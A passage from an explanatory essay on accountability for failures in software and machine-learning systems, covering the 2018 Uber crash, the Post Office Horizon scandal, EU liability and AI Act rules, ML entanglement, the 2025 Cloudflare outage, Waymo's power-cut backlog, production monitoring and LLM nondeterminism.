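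In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although the driver was partly at fault, because federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, the case looks like a moral crumple zone. Elish's idea is most useful here for asking about the other contributors, such as whoever decided that one person should watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

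Some philosophers think learning systems create a new problem, in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know enough about it and control it. A machine that learns while in use, he argued, develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, so neither is responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

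Critics mostly deny that unpredictability removes responsibility. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it off the lead near children. Similarly, a company that releases a system knowing it will sometimes behave unexpectedly has chosen to take that risk. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap will open only if people choose to design and govern these systems in a way that allows it. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that no gap exists because existing ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough.

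*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, separates four kinds of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain oneself, the public accountability of officials, and the duty to prevent future harm. One can be missing while the others remain. If a model makes a mistake that no careful developer could have foreseen, it may be unfair to blame anyone, but the company can still owe an explanation and compensation.

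The critics seem right that learning does not remove responsibility in general. Matthias's argument is also weaker for a model that stops learning before release, because its developer can at least test the version people will use. But he identified a real difficulty in assigning blame for particular mistakes. Ordinary software already poses a milder form of this difficulty. As the Mars lander shows, a large project can produce a fatal error without anyone being clearly negligent.

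### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often treated them as thieves. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty computer system.

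After 555 claimants sued the Post Office, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the original version had been far from robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. One bug was an interaction failure. When a branch moved money between two tills, Horizon could record the transfer twice because one terminal had not received the other's records. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

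A change in the law had made it harder for the subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been. If someone does, the party relying on the output must prove that the computer was working correctly.

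A defendant needs evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and in these cases the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled that evidence. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on branch transactions, but the Post Office often didn't get it, possibly because Fujitsu charged for access.

The presumption is also less reasonable than it sounds, because prosecutors don't pick accounts at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The software is right about 99.99 per cent of accounts but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts produce another 24, a third of all shortfalls come from the software. A court that relied on the system's general reliability would badly underestimate the chance that a given shortfall was false.

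But keeping section 69 might not have prevented the scandal. Fujitsu employees gave statements supporting Horizon anyway, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court examined the software in their cases. Full disclosure of the known bugs and the audit data could have helped even with the presumption in place.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It wanted any change to cover output generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, recommended putting the burden on the prosecution and looking most closely at complex systems whose results are probabilities.

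In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she replaced it with a version that would have removed the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reliable. She withdrew this too. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited a letter from the minister on stricter practice in other countries, such as Germany, where a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output.

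Other peers doubted that new rules would be enough. Lord Beamish, quoted in Parallel Parliament, thought the government had put reform in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could contest a computer error without proper access to the system behind it, and warned that the presumption would become less credible as AI produces more plausible but false information.

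The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed computer evidence. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who took part in the debate. The draft is meant to help parties comply with two existing provisions on hearsay, so it would not abolish the presumption. The minutes of the next meeting, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), do not mention the subject, and in mid-2026 the presumption was still in force.

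### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties that could help investigators after a failure. Most apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

- **Logging.** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
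- **Incident reports.** A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, ten days after a death, and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Explanations.** If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

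These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025.

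The Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", which seems broad enough to include a system that was only one of four necessary conditions. But the logging duty applies to each system separately. It doesn't require different owners to use common identifiers or record how their systems affected one another, so investigators could have complete logs from every system and still struggle to connect them. The right to an explanation will rarely help after an outage either, because it concerns decisions about individuals and excludes AI in critical infrastructure.

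Reporting duties also apply to ordinary software. The NIS 2 Directive (2022) requires operators of essential services in the EU to follow up a significant incident with a final report that includes its likely "root cause", the idea Cook objects to.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024), which deals with compensation, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not negligent. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability of this kind for software in 1996. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

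A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

For technically complex products there is a further presumption. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

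1. Even after disclosure, the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The claimant has shown that they are likely.

The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and says claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

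In effect, this is the reverse of the English presumption that a computer was working correctly. A driver in the position of the Toyota plaintiffs could ask for the source code and, if the experts could not settle the matter, would need to show only that a defect was likely. National courts will have to decide how likely the defect must be. Toyota could answer with evidence like NHTSA's search of complaints and warranty data.

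The directive also covers some interaction failures. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A manufacturer therefore can't always defend itself by showing that its device worked as specified. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

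But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data they use professionally. It would not compensate a passenger who lost a day to a ground stop, or a business that lost a day's sales because its email was down.

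## What changes when one component is learned from data

The board that investigated the Mars Polar Lander could compare the software with a written requirement and see what was missing. Investigators can rarely do this with a learned component, because engineers mostly use machine learning for tasks they can't write exact rules for, such as recognising a pedestrian. The component's behaviour therefore depends on its training data and on the data other components send it. Even an investigator who could explain every decision inside the model would still have to trace where that data came from.

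### Dependencies that run through data

Software engineers normally divide a system into parts with narrow interfaces, so that one team can change its part without disturbing the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning weakens these boundaries. They wrote from their experience as Google engineers, so the paper offers examples and advice but no measurements.

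"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes entanglement in learned models, where "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a delivery company predicts delays from the rainfall at two weather stations that nearly always agree. Each millimetre of rain delays a delivery by one minute, and the fitted model happens to give each station half the weight. Then station B breaks and reports zero. On a day with 10 millimetres of rain, the model predicts a delay of 5 minutes instead of 10, and no program reports an error. If the company retrains the model without station B, the weight on station A doubles, although nothing about station A has changed. Adding an input, choosing different training data or adjusting a setting of the learning program can have similar effects.

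Some of these dependencies bring no benefit. In one of the paper's examples, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones as a model input to ease the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone removes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products go wrong. Engineers can look for such inputs by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether its predictions get worse.

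Other programs can also use a model's output without its owners knowing. Suppose a bank's fraud team writes its model's risk scores to a shared log, and the marketing team's program starts using them to decide who gets a credit card offer. When the fraud team retrains its model and typical scores rise, fewer customers get offers, and neither team has any reason to connect the two events. Sculley and colleagues call the marketing team's program an undeclared consumer. Ordinary software has this problem too, since any program can read another's log. But a compiler can list the dependencies between pieces of code, while tools that do the same for data were much less common in 2015.

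Two systems can affect each other without exchanging any data. On a shop's web page, one model might choose which products to show and another which reviews, and both learn from clicks. If the product model improves, visitors click on different reviews. The review model learns from those clicks and changes its choices, which affects the clicks on products. A diagram of the software would not show this hidden feedback loop because it runs through the visitors.

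Learning a component from data also makes its failures harder to reproduce. An investigator recreating an earlier version of a model needs its training data and settings as well as the code. Even then, the result may differ slightly, because training often involves random choices and many processors working in parallel. A company can avoid part of this problem by keeping a copy of every model it releases. The investigator can then run the faulty version on the same inputs, but may still not know why training made it faulty.

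### When an improvement makes the system worse

Suppose a car's distance model always reads 10 per cent short, and a second model learns from its output when to brake. The second model learns that a reading of 45 metres means an obstacle 50 metres away. Then the team responsible for the distance model corrects the error. An obstacle at 45 metres now produces a reading of 45, which the second model still treats as 50, so the car brakes too late.

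Sculley and colleagues warned about silent corrections of this kind. They also described longer chains, in which engineers adapt a model to a new task by training a second model to correct its output, and later a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

The company in the braking example can solve its problem by retraining the second model. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that retraining isn't always enough. They use the term "self-defeating improvement" for a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after engineers have retrained the dependent model. They found several ways this can happen:

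- The improved output may lack information that the second model needs. If a model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, a model that uses its output to identify breeds will get worse.
- The information may be there in a form that the second model can't use. For example, a model that can only separate two groups with a straight line will do badly if the new output requires a curve.
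- The second model may have too few training examples to learn the new pattern.
- If the second model combines the outputs of two others, an improvement to one of them may remove a useful difference between them.

Replacing one component with a more accurate one can also make the whole system less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two pedestrian detectors and drives half the time in daylight. Detector A is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 55 per cent at night, or 75 per cent on average. Detector B is right 65 per cent of the time by day and 95 per cent at night, or 80 per cent on average. A third model learns to use A's predictions by day and B's at night, and is right 95 per cent of the time. Then the team replaces A with a new detector that makes exactly the same predictions as B. The new detector is right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 75 for A, but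 the system's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 80. Retraining the third model doesn't help, because both detectors now give it the same predictions.

Wu and colleagues also tested a realistic system, using a public collection of driving scenes. Two cameras mounted side by side see the same object in slightly different positions, and the difference is called disparity. A first model estimates the disparity at every point of the image, and a formula converts it into distance:

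distance = C ÷ disparity

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. Other models use the resulting three-dimensional map to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the first model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The version trained on disparity had a lower average disparity error, at 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each version. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

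| Detector | With the original model | With the improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The likely reason for the drop in car detection is that disparity errors matter more for distant objects. When the distance doubles, the same small disparity error causes roughly four times the error in distance. The new version was more accurate than the old one within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were relatively far away.

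The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, so the detectors should have benefited from the new version. But the researchers had also trained them on people further away. The new version probably made those people's outlines noisier, which seems to have made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed the distant people from the training data, the new version was better with both detectors. Point-RCNN then scored 34.20, still no higher than its score before the improvement.

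The losses for cars are only about one point, though they appear with both detectors. The researchers judged the new version by a measure that gives little weight to distant objects, so one could argue that it was never really an improvement. But any team that owns a single model has to choose some measure, and it often can't know what every later model needs.

Small changes that are each safe on their own can also be harmful together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that keeps adjusting itself while in use. In one configuration, the tenth round of adjustment introduced seven such changes at once. Afterwards the detector recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds did not undo the damage. Seven changes can form 120 combinations of two or more (2⁷ − 1 − 7), and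 testing each change alone covers none of them.

Teams can protect themselves from changes in another model's output by using a frozen copy until they have tested the new version. But the frozen copy gradually goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain several versions. Testing the whole system before each release is more direct but doesn't seem to be standard practice. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on digital twins, which are computer models that receive live data from a physical system and help to control it. It found that researchers typically develop and evaluate the components in isolation, although errors can spread between them once they are connected.

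### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a learned model to give every request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Customers can use the scores to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its inputs, and Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes to react to new kinds of bots.

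On 18 November 2025 this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) described the sequence in a report published the same day, with times in UTC:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to make it more secure and reliable. Programs that asked for a list of columns now also saw the columns of underlying tables that had been hidden before.
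2. The program that generated the input file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant. It had always received one set of columns. Now it received duplicates as well and put them in the file.
3. To save time, the software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for the model's inputs in advance, with a limit of 200. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.
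4. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles incoming requests, had no code to deal with this error and crashed. Visitors saw error pages.
5. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

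Cloudflare wrote that the file had doubled in size, but doubling 60 inputs gives only 120, well below the limit. The file must have contained more duplicates than that, and the company did not explain where they came from.

The failure was hard to recognise because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and every five minutes the program ran its query on some part of it. If that part already had the new permissions, the program produced a bad file; otherwise, it produced a good one. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers suspected an attack, especially since there had recently been several large ones. Cloudflare's status page, which does not depend on the company's own network, happened to go down at the same time.

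The engineers first investigated a storage service whose errors turned out to be a symptom. They were confident that the file was the trigger by 13:37, about two hours after the first errors, and had distributed a correct one by 14:30. Then a backlog of logins, made worse by retries, overwhelmed the site where customers manage their accounts. The debugging tools had also slowed the network, because they used a lot of processing power to add details to error reports.

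Most of the causes of this failure could also occur in a system without a learned component: the permission change, the imprecise query, the memory limit and the missing error handling. If the file had contained hand-written rules for spotting bots, the newer proxy could have crashed in the same way. The fast distribution left little time to notice a bad file, but hand-written rules would also need frequent updates, because attackers keep changing their methods.

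The model did help create the conditions for the failure, though, because it needed a list of inputs that another program generated automatically, which made the network depend on the result of a database query. On the older proxy, the failure also resembled a common one in learned components, in that customers saw no errors but their rules for blocking bots acted on wrong scores.

Ten years earlier, Sculley and colleagues had recommended two checks that would probably have helped. The first automatically verifies basic facts about a model's configuration, including the number of inputs, and could have stopped the file before it left the database. The second compares the model's predictions with normally observed outcomes, and would have raised an alarm once every request scored zero. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users, and to add more switches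 for turning off a function across the whole network.

Incidents in services built around AI often seem to have ordinary causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

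Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first asks for a confirmation check, presumably from the remote staff who assist the fleet. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but requests rose sharply and a backlog formed. Some cars had to wait for an answer, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

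Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. Normally five requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some of the waiting taxis were also blocking other taxis. When this happens, somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car as independent.

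The checks would have worked if the cars had needed help independently of one another, because then only a few would have needed it at any moment. Instead, the power cut caused many cars to need help at once. In the Microsoft outage, moving traffic to other servers relied on a similar assumption of independence.

Waymo did not say whether a learned component or a written rule triggers the requests, and the backlog could have formed either way. Machine learning probably matters indirectly, because developers can't list every situation a car will meet or test how it responds to each. They therefore need a fallback for doubtful cases, and that fallback is another component that can be overloaded.

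Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means fewer checks while the lights are out and other drivers may be confused. Waymo called the power cut the main cause of the congestion, but it didn't publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't judge how much the checks contributed.

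### What teams monitor in practice

Ordinary monitoring looks for crashes, slow responses and error messages. A learned component can give wrong answers without causing any of these, much as Cloudflare's older proxy gave wrong scores while it kept running. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to choose the five main problems they had with models in production. Silent failure came first, with 19 votes. In a separate question about building models into software, ten chose entanglement between several models.

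The researchers also asked how people find out that a model isn't working properly. Nineteen respondents mentioned feedback from users, 16 monitoring tools and seven system crashes. The sample was small and may not be typical, since only 33 of the 85 people who agreed to take part finished the survey. The researchers were also using the survey to evaluate their own safety protocol.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations, including banks and online shops. In six of the seven sessions, the main type of failure was bad data from inside the system, such as outdated, wrong or empty tables. One team found that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data for several months.

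Finding the source of such a fault is often slow. In five sessions, participants said they had no systematic overview of how their data and models depended on each other. One of these teams took "a pretty busy two weeks" to trace a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the program that imported the source data. The team recorded which version of each setting was in use, but had not connected those records to the monitoring. Another team had an automatically generated diagram and could quickly see which filter had reduced the number of samples.

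Monitoring gaps are often at the boundaries between teams. A data team may check the tables it delivers while the machine learning team watches the predictions, so a fault in between shows up only as a strange prediction. Adding alarms doesn't necessarily help, because the measurements also change for harmless reasons, such as a holiday or a sales campaign. One team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several measurements changed together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions shifted.

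It can also be hard to find out whether a model is right, because acting on its predictions changes what happens next. If a hospital treats the patients a model flags as at risk, it can't observe how they would have done without treatment. Two teams dealt with this by not acting on the predictions in a small share of cases. Others couldn't, because of regulation or the risk of losses. Leest and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not examine the participants' monitoring systems, so they may have missed some practices.

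The research literature has similar gaps. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources published up to 2026, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. It divided a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an AI agent takes, the computers and networks, and the application that uses the results. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four.

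Only systems with AI agents have all five layers, and a company can combine several tools, but somebody then has to connect their results, which the focus groups found difficult. In the review, locating the root cause across components was the most common challenge, mentioned by 31 sources. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30, but only ten sources offered any help with them. By contrast, 18 sources addressed how to detect and measure changes in data, which only nine had reported as a challenge.

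There is also little evidence of how well the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and 24 described tests offline or under controlled conditions. Only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system.

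## How far a model's own decisions can be explained

If engineers trace a harmful decision to a learned component and find that all its input data was correct, they still have to explain what the model did with that data. How hard this is depends partly on who is asking and what they have access to.

### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people who need to know why it did something can't find out. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Many people lack the training to understand a system even when they can see it. The third source is specific to machine learning, where a model can weigh thousands of measurements at once in ways that don't match any reasoning a person could follow.

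Secrecy and lack of training are as much a problem with ordinary software. Barr could read Toyota's code only in a secure room, and few jurors could have judged it without expert witnesses. A court order can overcome secrecy and an expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither removes the opacity that comes from machine learning, because the engineers who built the model face it too.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, looked at the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. She divided it by what they may fail to know:

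- which algorithm the program follows, meaning the general rules that turn an input into an output
- how the code carries out that algorithm
- how the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine

People can know one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two of their standard software packages were meant to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Reading the code also can't reveal that a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory during one run, a known problem for telescopes carried by balloons.

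| What someone may not know | Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Usually known, because people wrote it, though years of patches can obscure it | Engineers know the training procedure but not the rule the model learned |
| How the code carries it out | Readable, though large programs are hard to map | The code is short, but nobody knows what most of the weights contribute |
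| How it ran this time | Depends on data, timing and hardware | The same, and on a shared server also on other people's requests |

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, multiplying them by weights learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can trace every step. But a language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce a single word. At one per second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to check them, and the check would show only that the arithmetic was right.

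The main difficulty that machine learning adds is therefore that the algorithm is unknown. Some ordinary software comes close to this. Creel describes climate models to which scientists keep adding modules, along with patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory. Still, a programmer had a reason for each patch, whereas nobody chose the individual weights of a neural network, so nobody can give the reason for them.

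### The Uber crash, second by second

The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 combined a learned classifier with many rules written by engineers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. A woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The car first detected her by radar, then classified her using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

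| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
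| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber's written rules explain most of this table. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. So with each new label, the software disregarded the earlier evidence that the woman was moving sideways, and for about four seconds it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

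The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres away when the label first changed to "bicycle". That was enough room to stop, since the car would have needed roughly 42 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking.

When the software detected the emergency, only about 22 metres were left, too little to stop within those limits. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. But the software did not warn her until the second was over. Even then it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if this would prevent the collision altogether.

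Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's software. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. This is another feature interaction problem, which Uber solved by removing one of the features. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

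The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and was looking down again from 6 seconds to 1 second before the impact. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for reducing the crew from two people to one.

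The car's data record each time the classifier changed its label, but not what in the lidar readings led to the change. The NTSB said the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. This explains the bad predictions better than the missing label. The NTSB also described how the software predicted the paths of pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, so it must have been able to recognise some of them.

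Uber could prevent a repeat without knowing why the labels changed. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's system on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The opacity of the classifier was therefore a fairly small obstacle in this case. It would be a bigger one in a car where a single network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because investigators would have fewer written rules to examine.

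### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Investigators usually need to reproduce a model's output before they can test an explanation of it, and this is harder than it should be with language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

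In September 2025, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

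Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors in graphics chips, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order. He pointed out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gives exactly the same result each time. He traced the differences to something else:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.
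2. To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
3. The programs that do the arithmetic divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions.
4. The probabilities therefore shift very slightly with the traffic. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes out on top, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

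The server as a whole is deterministic, in that the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But a customer can't see or repeat the requests other customers were making at the time.

The fix is to make the programs add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Other engineers have since reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34 per cent in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. *CoRun* (2026) reports a different method, which pads batches to control their shape and processes 15 to 324 per cent more than the original approach. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable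 answer can slow down everything processed alongside it. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56 per cent. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly use repeatable inference for debugging and verification. If so, the live systems whose failures need explaining usually run without it.

Besides traffic, the reuse of stored results can invisibly change a model's output. Servers store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later request starts the same way. This saves a lot of computation with AI agents, which send their whole history again at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on 80 multi-step tasks, sending requests one at a time so that batches could not vary. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token, but when reuse was turned on, one model diverged from the recomputed version in 37.4 per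 cent of tasks. The figure was 82.5 per cent when the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each, as people often do to run models on cheaper machines. In an agent, one different token can change a command, and the result of that command affects everything the agent does next.

The researchers also ran single maths problems. Reusing stored results made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the changes. When the researchers restored the stored results to their earlier state, the runs became repeatable again. But this state is not part of the request, and companies don't normally record it.

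Without such a record, an investigator can only resend the prompt many times. If a harmful answer is as rare as "New York City" was in He's experiment, there is a 45 per cent chance that 100 attempts won't produce it (0.992¹⁰⁰). This is much like hunting for a race condition in ordinary software. Engineers know how to remove the variation, though doing so has drawbacks. Even if the model then gives the same wrong answer 1,000 times, they still have to find out why.

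### Scores for each model input

Attribution methods score each model input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Many need only the model's inputs and outputs, so engineers can apply them to almost any model. LIME, one of the best known, was introduced by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. In an example that Creel discusses, a diagnostic system reports "flu" without giving reasons, and LIME supplies the doctor with a rationale. SHAP, another popular method, uses the Shapley value, the same rule that can divide responsibility for an outage among the conditions that led to it.

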